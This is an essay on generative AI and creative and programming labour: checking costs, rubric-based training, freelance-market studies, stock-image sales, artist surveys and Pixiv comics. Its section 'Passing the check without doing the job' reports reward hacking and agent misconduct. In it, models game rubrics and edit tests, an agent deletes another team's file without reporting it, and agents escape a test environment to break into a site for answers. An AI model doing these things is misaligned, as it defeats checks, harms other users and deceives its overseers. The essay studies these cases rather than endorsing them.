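In a 2024 forecast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar distinction between easy-to-learn tasks, which have an observable measure of success, and hard-to-learn tasks, which depend on many details of the situation and lack an objective measure to learn from. Catalini and colleagues report that he estimated AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Allowing for hard-to-learn tasks lowered the estimate to less than 0.53 percent. Both figures reflect the AI tools of the time and are a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026, but the distinction doesn't depend on them.

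Catalini and colleagues make checking central. Their full model applies the two conditions described earlier, an affordable machine and an affordable check, to every task in the economy, which gives four groups:

| | The firm can afford to check | The firm can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is cheaper than the worker | "Safe industrial": automate and check | "Runaway risk": automation pays, but errors go unseen |
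| Worker is cheaper than the machine | "Artisan": people do the work and others can check it | "Pure tacit": people do the work and others can't readily check it |

The two costs change for different reasons. The model sets the cost of automating a task at

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge),

so it falls as computers and data accumulate. More computing power alone does not lower the cost of checking.

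Suppose an economy has ten tasks. Machines can do six of them more cheaply than people, people can afford to check five, and four tasks are in both groups. Firms then automate four tasks safely and could automate two more without proper checks. If computing power grows until machines are cheaper for all ten tasks, but people can still afford to check only five, firms automate five tasks safely and could automate the other five without proper checks. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check. In this example, it grows from 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

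In the model, only checked output adds to production. The rest uses up resources and does harm equal to

(1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI labour,

where alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI does what people intended. The capacity to check therefore limits how much good AI does, but where firms bear little of the harm, it need not limit how much AI they use or how many people they replace. Murray notes that reviewers can no longer keep up with AI-written code and that it often ships regardless.

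Catalini and colleagues expect pay for measurable work, including much that people used to call creative, to fall towards the cost of computing, however complex or prestigious the work is. They expect value to move to responsibility for results, and to work that buyers want for its status or human connection. On this view, a painter whose collectors want her name on the canvas is safer than an anonymous illustrator or a programmer who works to a precise specification.

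The gap between the cost of automation and the cost of checking may also widen over time. When experts correct a machine, their corrections become training data for the next one, which makes automation cheaper, an effect called the "codifier's curse". Meanwhile, firms that automate junior work remove the practice through which people become expert checkers, which makes checking more expensive.

This theory uses assumed cost curves and doesn't measure how many tasks fall into each group, but it fits Wei's point about work done in advance. A good test suite makes checking affordable, which moves a task from the right-hand column to the left. In the model, running the tests then counts as part of the machine's work.

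### Can AI practise without a firm standard?

The argument that creative work will lag assumes that AI can't improve through practice at work that is hard to check. Whether that holds depends on why the work is hard to check. Wei mentions an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet whose benefits would take years to establish. Money or better software can supply the labour to check the essay, but money helps much less with the diet because researchers still have to wait for the results. People can look at a painting in moments, but they may never agree on how good it is. Work that is merely expensive to check will probably be automated sooner than work where people have to wait for results or can't agree on quality.

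Developers deal with disagreement by asking people for preferences. Usually, people choose the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Gunjal and colleagues warn that these models tend to pick up on superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting.

One proposed alternative is a rubric, a checklist that an AI judge applies to each answer. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. Essential items weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a concert poster is judged on whether it gives the date (essential), is legible from across the street (important) and uses the venue's colours (optional). A poster with the date and the colours but tiny lettering scores (1.0 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.65. A test suite is a rubric with a single item.

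On HealthBench, training with rubrics that another AI had written from reference answers gave the 35.9 percent mentioned above. Rubrics written by doctors gave 34.8 percent, and AI-written rubrics without reference answers gave 32.0 percent. Having the judge mark each answer from 1 to 10 gave 23.9 percent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from splitting a vague judgement into smaller questions, and some of it comes from knowing what a good answer contains. A generic checklist did worse than one written for each question, so a design studio would probably need a new rubric for each brief.

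Other developers have applied the method to writing. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one system that compares pieces of creative writing using stated principles, and another that draws up new requirements for each long text. *Writer-R1* (2026) adds up a judge's marks and divides them by the maximum possible. If the judge fails to return a valid mark, the text gets a default reward of 0.4, regardless of its quality. Test suites can crash too, but a program doesn't usually get partial credit when that happens.

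The strongest result for fiction comes from Motwani and colleagues, who trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to write short stories. A frozen copy of the same model compared stories in pairs on a single criterion, and each story's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a criterion and gave it half the total weight. The method relied on the model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one, so they tested this first. Before this training, the model wrote several stories and picked the best, and a stronger AI judge usually chose that story over a single attempt.

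Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5 percent of the time. This kind of training can therefore improve creative writing without human ratings, a larger teacher model or a correctness standard. But the annotators did not compare the model's stories with human writing. The trained model also still lost most comparisons with a model twice its size that had not had this training, although its win rate rose from 12.1 to 40.0 percent.

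In the study, the way answers were judged mattered more for fiction, which lacks a clear standard of correctness, than for health questions. Replacing pairwise choices with absolute marks cut the win rate on a fiction benchmark from 73.9 to 55.7 percent. On HealthBench, the same change only reduced the improvement over the original model from 14.6 to 13.4 percent. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists every side effect, are easier to verify, so absolute marks already capture most of the information. For stories, the judge does much better when it has something to compare. AI judges still disagreed on another writing benchmark, where two of the three gave the trained model higher rubric marks than the original and the third gave it slightly lower ones (40.0, down from 40.8).

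### Passing the check without doing the job

In the same study, a model trained against a fixed rubric learned to raise its score without consistently writing better. Its reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Its stories repeated phrases, and a few contained stray words in other languages. When the researchers trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot, the marks for that criterion kept rising while the stories as a whole got worse after about 100 steps.

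Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It is a problem for code as well, since a model told to make the tests pass might edit the tests instead of repairing the program. Human inspectors and AI judges can both miss such tricks, so Efroni plants detectable shortcuts in coding tasks and uses software to record which models take them. A milder version occurs in mathematics, where a check of the final answer alone would accept faulty steps of reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that penalise those steps.

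The security start-up Gray Swan began publishing rates of cheating by AI agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Software that measured only free space would have passed this run.

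AI agents can also go well beyond the task when they cheat. The Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The nearly eightyfold difference between models on the same test suggests that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training against checks, although twenty-five scenarios can't represent all paid programming and the rates don't show how often an agent would cheat on an employer's own projects. Occasional inspection may be enough for a model that cheats in 8 runs out of 1,000. If a model cheats in 628, a passed test means very little and people have to read the work again, which brings back the labour that a16z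 expected to protect programmers.

A check can also mislead even when nobody games it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its developer validated it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool isn't generative AI, but the example also applies to Wei's fourth property, because a check can be fast, inexpensive and objective and still measure the wrong thing.

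### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Despite the progress with rubrics, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and so overstate how close AI is to doing the whole job. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Motwani and colleagues, who are trying to close the gap, agree that it has widened as reinforcement learning has grown.

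However, people also use AI for tasks it can't practise. Motwani and colleagues cite a figure of 56.4 percent for the share of language model use that is open-ended, such as writing, advice and brainstorming. Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A widening gap between AI's ability at tasks it can practise and at open-ended ones therefore needn't produce an equal gap in its effects on jobs.

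Tasks can also be open-ended in different ways. A research project takes weeks, and an early mistake can ruin all the work that follows. An illustration is open-ended because nobody can specify the right picture in advance, but a machine can make one in seconds and a client can quickly reject it. The rejected papers are therefore better evidence about the prospects of scientists, or of architects of large software systems, than of illustrators.

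## What happened to creative workers who sell their work piece by piece?

A client who switches from a freelance illustrator to an image generator doesn't post the next job. Salaried work responds more slowly. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that employment contracts are rigid and that most jobs combine tasks AI can do with tasks it can't, such as managing staff. Freelance websites break work into single tasks, so displacement should appear there early. They also offer design, writing and programming side by side, so they are a fair place to test a16z's proposed order of displacement, with artists first and programmers long afterwards.

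The main studies of these sites follow them only until 2023. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which generate images, became available to the public between April and September 2022, and ChatGPT followed on 30 November. The studies therefore measure the effect over a few months of tools far weaker than those of 2026.

### Jobs for designers, writers and coders

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered design, image editing and art with people in less affected occupations, before and after DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022. Relative to the comparison group, the design, image editing and art freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1 percent and their earnings on the site fell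 by 5.2 percent. Writers, proofreaders and copy-editors had similar relative declines after ChatGPT launched, of 2 percent in monthly jobs and 5.2 percent in earnings.

The figures for jobs are probably too low. Among writers, the chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level. Writers who did find work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together these imply

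0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86,

or a fall of roughly 14 percent in jobs, not 2 percent. The likely reason for the gap is that most freelancers start no job in most months. Economists usually get percentage changes from logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, and the substitute that Hui and colleagues used doesn't give true percentages when so many of the values are zero. They also saw only the profiles that still existed in April 2023, so anyone who had given up and closed an account is missing.

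Hui and colleagues found that better freelancers did not lose less, using several measures of quality including past earnings, client ratings and hourly rates. If anything, those who had earned more lost more. This may be because the best freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared, or because weaker freelancers gained more from using AI themselves. Either explanation would make sense where clients only need a picture that is good enough, because they have little reason to pay extra for an excellent one.

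The average freelancer in this study earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so for many it was a side income. Hui and colleagues could not see what these freelancers earned elsewhere.

Counting the jobs that clients post, instead of the jobs that freelancers get, gives larger losses. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analysed 1.2 million fixed-price job posts on another large platform, which they don't name, from July 2021 to July 2023. Their comparison group was work they classed as "manual-intensive", namely data entry and audio and video services. Relative to that group, posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and posts for image work fell by 17 percent after the image generators arrived. By field, the changes were:

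| Field | Tool whose release the study tests | Change in job posts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | ChatGPT | −30% |
| Software, websites and apps | ChatGPT | −21% |
| Graphic design | Image generators | −18% |
| 3D modelling | Image generators | −16% |
| Engineering | ChatGPT | −10% |

The averages in the paper make it possible to retrace the figure for writing. Demirci and colleagues took the logarithm of the number of weekly posts in each field and country, so that a difference between two values stands for a percentage change. After ChatGPT the average for writing fell by 0.49. Data entry fell by 0.24, and audio and video by 0.07 each, which makes an average fall of about 0.13 for the comparison group. The difference is −0.36, and

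e^(−0.36) ≈ 0.70,

which is a fall of 30 percent.

Data entry, which mostly means filling in and editing spreadsheets, lost far more than audio or video did. If ChatGPT took some of that work, the comparison group is partly affected and the true loss for writers is larger than estimated. Leaving data entry out would raise the estimate to about 34 percent. Anyone who repeated the study today would need a different comparison group, since AI now produces audio and video as well.

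To test whether ChatGPT was the cause, Demirci and colleagues counted Google searches that paired its name with a type of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". Fields with more of these searches lost more job posts. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with an 8 percent drop in posts. A general slump in freelancing would not produce that pattern, but a slump concentrated in the same fields could.

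*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), the published version of the study, adds that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, and that more freelancers competed for them. Average pay per job can rise while freelancers as a group earn less, because the simple, low-paid jobs have dropped out of the average.

### Did coders really lose as much as artists?

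Demand for coders on this platform fell by about as much as demand for graphic designers, which fits poorly with a16z's argument. Artists lost work first only because image generators came out a few months before ChatGPT.

A second large study differs on coding. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. They labelled each group using OpenAI's GPT-4o and corrected the labels by hand. Work was "substitutable" if a non-expert with a language model could do it about as well as it was done before, without an expert's help. It was "complementary" if it still needed an expert but the model would at least halve the expert's time. They labelled 12 groups substitutable, mostly writing and translation, and 59 complementary, including most programming. The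 other 45 were "unaffected" and served as the comparison.

After ChatGPT's release, job posts for work it could substitute for fell by 7 percent while posts for unaffected work grew, a fall of 25 percent relative to unaffected work. The 7 percent is work that disappeared, and the rest is growth that writers and translators would probably have shared in. Relative to unaffected work, posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent, and posts for real-estate writing, such as property descriptions, fell by 52 percent. The losses were concentrated in jobs lasting up to three weeks.

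Translation between Western European languages fell by 23 percent. Checking a translation is about as hard as producing one, and a client who can't read the language can't check it at all. Many clients seem to have gone without a full check, so the difficulty of checking did not prevent translators from losing work.

The number of posts for complementary work did not change significantly overall, though machine-learning programming jobs rose by 24 percent and jobs programming AI chatbots nearly tripled. Posts for novices in complementary fields fell by about 15 percent, so the remaining work went to people with more experience.

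Part of the disagreement over coding comes from the comparison groups. ChatGPT could not make pictures when it was released, so Teutloff and colleagues counted graphic design and illustration as unaffected. But image generators had already been available for months, and on the other platform they had apparently cut demand for graphic design by 18 percent. If image generators also reduced demand on the platform Teutloff and colleagues studied, the comparison group was doing worse than it otherwise would have, and the study understates what writers and coders lost. The study also cannot show whether artists or programmers lost more, because it measures programmers' losses against a group that includes artists.

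The jobs also differed. Demirci and colleagues studied only fixed-price jobs, and many of their software posts were for websites and apps. A shop owner can open a new web page and check that the order form works almost as easily as they can judge a picture. Machine-learning projects need more expertise to specify and to judge. a16z's conclusion was about "systems building", which hardly any of these jobs involved, so this evidence counts less against that conclusion than against the headline about programmers. Some of the 21 percent may also be unrelated to AI. Demirci and colleagues left out cryptocurrency jobs because that industry was in a downturn, which could also have affected web and app developers.

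Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports a similar finding for simple work in later data from Upwork. The company found that generative AI is replacing repetitive, low-complexity jobs while demand for AI-related work grows. Upwork makes its money from freelancers and their clients, so it has a reason to stress the growth.

### Fewer works posted, or fewer works sold?

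Researchers can count the pictures artists post online more easily than the pictures they sell, but posts and sales can change for different reasons. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2025) studied DeviantArt, a site where artists show and sell their work and companies look for recruits. On 11 November 2022, the site launched its own image generator, DreamUp, and artists discovered that their pictures would become AI training data by default.

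Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts between January 2021 and December 2023. She left out artists who had taken up AI. After the launch, the digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works a month than expected from the comparison with the craft makers. A few very prolific artists account for some of this gap, which shrank to 14 percent when she capped the most extreme monthly totals.

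Of these artists, 1,467 also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists in that group posted 24 percent fewer works on DeviantArt but only 6 percent fewer on Instagram, and the Instagram fall was not statistically significant. They were still making art but posting less of it on DeviantArt, so the drop there does not show that they were displaced. Their works did not get noticeably fewer views or comments than before, so Lin thinks fear of future competition, or anger, is a likelier motive than the loss of an audience. The one artist in nine who adopted AI posted 55 to 60 percent more.

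Photographers have withdrawn work too. The Association of Photographers, a British professional body, found a 46 percent drop in the pictures its members show publicly on their own websites, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The association says members probably fear that AI companies will copy their pictures without permission. Photographers who hide their portfolios may lose commissions, but that loss would result from AI training rather than from clients choosing AI pictures. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese-style art site, cut their uploads more than comic artists did, and fear of copying could also explain that result.

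### A picture market that let AI in

The best evidence on sales comes from a stock-image platform, where businesses, bloggers and journalists buy ready-made pictures. In December 2022 the platform began accepting AI images as long as sellers labelled them, but it banned AI images featuring real brands, mainly because of copyright. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses the branded pictures as a comparison group. The data cover 1,841 search terms, such as "tennis ball" or the name of a coffee chain, and about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

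The platform charges the same for every picture, whether a person or an AI made it. A buyer might pay $30 a month for ten images, and the artist gets a third of the price, or $1 per image. The researchers could see only whether each image had sold at least once by certain dates, not every individual sale, but most images sell once or never.

Goldberg has since presented newer estimates, in Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. They differ a good deal from the earlier ones in size, though not in direction:

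| Change in markets that admitted AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all kinds | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists, all kinds | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| New images made without AI | about 800 fewer a month | −15% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | a substantial fall | −28% |

Suppose a market had 100 sales a month before AI pictures arrived. On the newer estimates, it would have 182 afterwards, of which 110 (about 60 percent) would be AI pictures and 72 would be pictures made without AI. Low production costs explain why sellers could offer so many AI pictures. But both kinds cost the buyer the same, so buyers must have found AI pictures that suited them at least as well.

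If 29 percent fewer artists shared 28 percent fewer sales, the average artist who stayed and did not use AI sold about as many pictures as before. This suggests that most of the loss fell on the artists who left. Goldberg says in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) that they were "probably lower-quality artists". But the measured quality of pictures made without AI rose by only about 2 percent after the change, so the difference between those who left and those who stayed was probably small.

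On Upwork, by contrast, the top freelancers were not spared. The stock site's fixed prices may explain the difference. A client on Upwork saves a lot by replacing an expensive designer, but a good human picture on the stock site costs no more than an AI one.

Buyers appear to have gained, since they had more pictures to choose from at the same price and bought more of them. Goldberg and Lam's measure of quality rose by 2 percent in the earlier estimates and 10 percent in the newer ones. They trained a model on which pictures sold before AI arrived and used it to predict how well each new picture would have sold then, so the measure misses any change in taste. The gain in variety is less clear. The 2025 paper reports an increase of 28 to 35 percent, but the 2026 summary describes the AI pictures as heavily concentrated in a narrow range of features, which may limit their value. Neither version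 adds up the gains and losses for everyone involved.

Artists who stop selling pictures of tennis balls may start photographing branded shop fronts instead. This would add artists to the comparison group and make the exit from the other markets look larger than it was. This shift probably isn't the whole explanation, since sales of pictures made without AI fell while total sales rose, as one would expect if buyers had switched to AI images.

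Legal requirements seem to have protected some sellers. A picture of a recognisable person needs that person's written permission, which is harder to arrange for an AI-generated face. Goldberg and Lam found that markets for pictures without people lost considerably more of their traditional artists than markets for pictures of people. A missing permission can bring a lawsuit, so the harm from an error mattered here even though there is no standard for judging one portrait more correct than another.

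### What artists say about their income

Many illustrators and photographers never use such platforms and find clients through agents, recommendations and their own websites. The main evidence about them comes from surveys. Professional bodies run several of these surveys and also campaign for stricter rules on AI.

The Association of Photographers surveyed its members in January 2025 and again a year later, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. In the second survey, 58 percent said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that this share was unchanged from the first survey, but the average reported loss had more than doubled.

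About 600 of the association's 3,000 members replied, and 58 percent of them said they had lost work. If none of the 2,400 members who didn't reply had lost work, the share for the whole membership would be 12 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 92 percent. The true figure is presumably well inside that range and may be below 58 percent, since photographers who have lost work have more reason to fill in the form. Respondents also had to judge why a client had stopped calling, and they could not easily tell whether the client had hired a cheaper photographer or bought an AI subscription.

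The respondents' income still rose by 10 percent over the year, which is compatible with the downward trend in commissions that PetaPixel describes. The 58 percent includes photographers who lost one small job to AI as well as those who lost most of their clients, and either may have found other work. The remaining commissions may also have been larger, as they were on the freelance platform that Demirci and colleagues studied. And photographers who went out of business may have left the association before the second survey. The rise in income is therefore a good reason not to assume that the 58 percent who lost work all became poorer, but it doesn't show that AI did the profession no harm.

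The Association of Illustrators' survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, has no calculable response rate, because its invitation asks people to share the link with illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates, and nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. The invitation also tells people that the results will support campaigning, though it does ask for replies from those whom AI has not affected. The illustrators' and photographers' associations have also joined other creators' groups in publishing a report which, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, blames unregulated AI for lost jobs.

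Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) screened respondents more carefully for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, an academic survey of 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 at a professional convention or through artists they trusted, and the other 343 online after asking them for evidence such as a portfolio. Three quarters made their living mainly from art.

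Of these artists, 54 percent said generative AI had reduced their income, and 43 percent reported no effect. A larger share, 90 percent, said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. People can usually report money they received more reliably than offers that never came, so the 54 percent is probably the better guide. Even that may be too high for artists in general, because 99 percent of the sample disliked generative AI, and Jiang and colleagues warn that people with strong feelings about it were more likely to take the survey.

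In Japan, a Freelance League survey found that only about 12 percent of creative workers, including manga artists and illustrators, had lost income because of generative AI, according to the news summary *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026). The gap between 12 and 54 percent on much the same question could reflect differences between countries and trades, but much of it is probably due to how each survey found its respondents.

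Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) finds that US job advertisements for creative professionals rose between two dates six months apart. Adobe calls this redistribution rather than replacement. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI image tools to the same professionals, and the rise could be seasonal. Job advertisements are also a poor measure of commissions. A company might hire one designer who uses AI and stop buying from five illustrators, and the advertisements would show an increase. Makridis's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) examines data on the whole labour market for artists, which are a better test of what happens to artists as a group.

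### How a commission gets cheaper

Surveys and job counts can show that freelancers lost work, but they can't show how a particular price fell. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in design, software, marketing and writing between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen were in both groups.

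A designer who had moved into academic writing said his fellow freelancers once had an unwritten rule against making a logo for less than five dollars, but people now charged one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another freelancer, who works in search-engine optimisation and social media, asked a client why the offer was so low. The client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." As Hasan points out, the claim was enough to lower the offer without the client having to try it, so a task can lose value because clients believe AI can do it, whether or not AI does it well.

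Hasan calls the freelancers' position the "adoption bind". Each of them uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so everyone expects the work to take less time, and prices fall. One graphic designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now took AI 15 minutes at most. A designer paid per logo gains if the fee stays the same. If the fee falls in proportion to the hours, the client gets all the benefit, and the designer has to find many more clients to earn what she did before.

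Only three of the thirty interviewees described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most of the thirty were students whom Hasan reached through personal contacts and Facebook groups. The interviews are good evidence that prices can fall in this way, but we can infer little from them about how often that happens.

Deadlines have also shortened for some artists. A third of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues said clients or employers now expected faster work, while 65 percent had noticed no change. *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* also mentions shorter deadlines and lower fees, often with a demand that the artist use AI. Clients may therefore get more pictures per month for the same fee.

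Some of the artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed said that publishers discouraged or banned AI, while advertisers were more relaxed about it. One scientific illustrator wrote that art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it. Clients who objected cited copyright, quality and reputation. These preferences protect some illustrators for now, and they have little to do with whether a picture can be wrong.

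Other clients use AI for routine work, notice that the result reads like a machine's or contains mistakes, and then pay a person to correct it for less than they once paid for original work. Freelancers describe this pattern in Rajpal's *From Producing to Validating* (2026), whose interviews are still under way. Translators went through this earlier, when agencies began sending them machine drafts to revise for lower rates. Rajpal argues that the lower rates are often unfair, because finding an error in fluent text can take more care than translating from scratch.

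a16z treated the labour of checking as protection for the people who do it. In these accounts, freelancers are still paid to check the output (v in the earlier cost model), but clients see a nearly finished product and price the remaining work as a small correction. Where a bad output does little harm, the client may be right not to pay for a thorough check.

Software freelancers have more bargaining power at this stage. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. Clients can print a slightly odd illustration, but they can't sell a half-working program. This is the difference a16z had in mind. It helps senior developers and not beginners, who used to learn on the part that clients now generate. The same developer said that AI had replaced all junior positions. This is one man's account,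 but it fits Teutloff and colleagues' finding that posts for novices fell in work that AI complements.

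## Within one trade, does work with stricter requirements hold out longer?

Illustrators and airline pilots differ in pay, training, licensing and much else, so a difference in how AI affects them is weak evidence about the role of correctness. A better test is to compare people who do nearly the same work under different requirements. If a16z's reasoning is right, AI should displace the work with stricter requirements later.

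### Illustrations and comics on Pixiv

On 3 October 2022 the writing service NovelAI added an image generator. It used Stable Diffusion and was unusually good at the anime and manga style of Pixiv, a site where amateurs and professionals post single illustrations and comics. By November, AI accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics. A comic character needs the same hair and clothes in every panel, and the generator changed such details from one picture to the next even when the prompt stayed the same.

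Consistency between panels is a correctness standard, since any reader can see if the heroine's jacket changes. The two kinds of work are otherwise much alike. Both are quick to check, a bad result harms nobody, and the creator can discard it and try again. Comparing them therefore nearly isolates one of the four meanings of correctness, whether an agreed standard exists.

Kim and colleagues followed 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted on Pixiv before the launch, and used the comic artists as the comparison group. The researchers used Poisson regression, which gives true percentages even when many monthly totals are zero, as they were in the Upwork study. Their estimate for illustrators was −0.107, and

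e^(−0.107) ≈ 0.899,

which is a fall of 10.1 percent in monthly uploads relative to comic artists. In the eight months before the launch, the two groups' uploads had moved together.

Fewer than one in 200 of these illustrators posted mostly AI pictures after the launch, and newcomers to the site made about 90 percent of the AI work. Illustrators among these newcomers each posted around 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. The most prolific 1 percent of established illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 percent, while the less prolific half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details.

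Among commercial creators, who link to shops or paid subscriptions in most of their posts, the gap between illustrators and comic artists was larger, at 14.3 percent. It is tempting to conclude that illustrators with money at stake retreated furthest, but the study's own coefficients point elsewhere. Taking non-commercial comic artists as the baseline, they imply these changes after the launch:

| | Comic artists | Illustrators | Illustrators relative to comic artists |
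|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial | baseline | −9.4% | −9.4% |
| Commercial | +12.1% | −3.9% | −14.3% |

Commercial illustrators cut back less than hobbyists did. The gap is wider for commercial creators because commercial comic artists posted more.

### Fewer bookmarks, especially in some franchises

Illustrators on Pixiv care how many users bookmark their pictures because they make a living by turning viewers into subscribers and customers. After the launch, illustrations made without AI gained roughly 28 to 32 percent fewer new bookmarks each than comics did, relative to the earlier trend. Artists' fear of having their work copied could explain fewer uploads but not fewer bookmarks, so this result suggests that AI pictures were competing for viewers' attention. But some viewers may have switched from illustrations to comics, in which case part of the gap is a gain for comics.

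Kim and colleagues also compared franchises, since about three quarters of the illustrations are fan art of games, comics and cartoons. For each franchise, they divided monthly AI illustrations after the launch by total monthly illustrations before it. A franchise that received 1,000 illustrations a month before the launch and 300 AI illustrations a month after it scores 0.3. The video game *Genshin Impact* had the highest score, while the comic *Jujutsu Kaisen* had almost no AI illustrations.

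Illustrations lost more bookmarks where AI was more common. The fitted line has a slope of −1.204, so a score of 0.3 goes with a further loss of

1 − e^(−1.204 × 0.3) ≈ 30 percent

compared with a franchise that had no AI pictures. For uploads the slope is only −0.146, or about 4 percent at the same score, and it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that AI pictures drew viewers away is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this made illustrators post less. The franchises also differ in other ways that could matter, such as how strictly their owners enforce copyright.

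The 15 percent of illustrators most exposed to AI adapted by using fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI pictures. They also spread their work over slightly more franchises, perhaps so that AI would not crowd all of them at once.

None of this measures income, and an artist who posts less on Pixiv may earn as much elsewhere. The data also end six months after the launch. Comic artists are an imperfect comparison group because about a fifth of them also drew many illustrations, so the true effect on illustrators may be larger. Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan's Manga Artists and Illustrators* reports a later finding by the newspaper Nikkei that about one in five illustrators in Japan had earned less in the past year because of AI. That figure doesn't separate people who draw comics from people who draw single pictures.

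### Did comics stay protected?

The need for consistency protected comic artists only while generators were very bad at it. Suppose a later generator draws a matching panel half the time. The chance that all 20 panels of a short comic match at the first attempt is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. But someone who regenerates each bad panel until it matches needs only about 40 attempts in total, and can spot the bad ones at a glance. A standard that is quick to check can therefore go from keeping AI out almost completely to hardly keeping it out at all within a few years.

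By May 2026 researchers had built systems for this purpose. *MangaFlow* (2026) describes a system that turns a short prompt into a story plan, lays out the pages, draws the panels and places the dialogue. It stores reference pictures of the characters and scenes for each part of the story and reuses them, so faces and clothes change less from page to page. The demonstration is a complete four-page manga made from a single prompt.

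Commercial publishers were already selling AI-generated comics. Kotaku (2026) reported that on 6 January 2026 a four-volume AI-generated manga, *My Dear Wife, Will You Be My Lover?*, was the best-selling young adult title at Comic C'moA, Japan's largest e-book shop, and ninth across the whole shop. Reviews were mixed, and Bleeding Cool's *Japan's Bestselling YA Comic Book Of 2026 Was Generated By A.I* (2026) mentions complaints about repetitive art and dialogue. One bestseller doesn't measure how much work comic artists have lost, but it shows that a comic's need for consistency no longer keeps AI out of the market.

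### A client's brief as a standard

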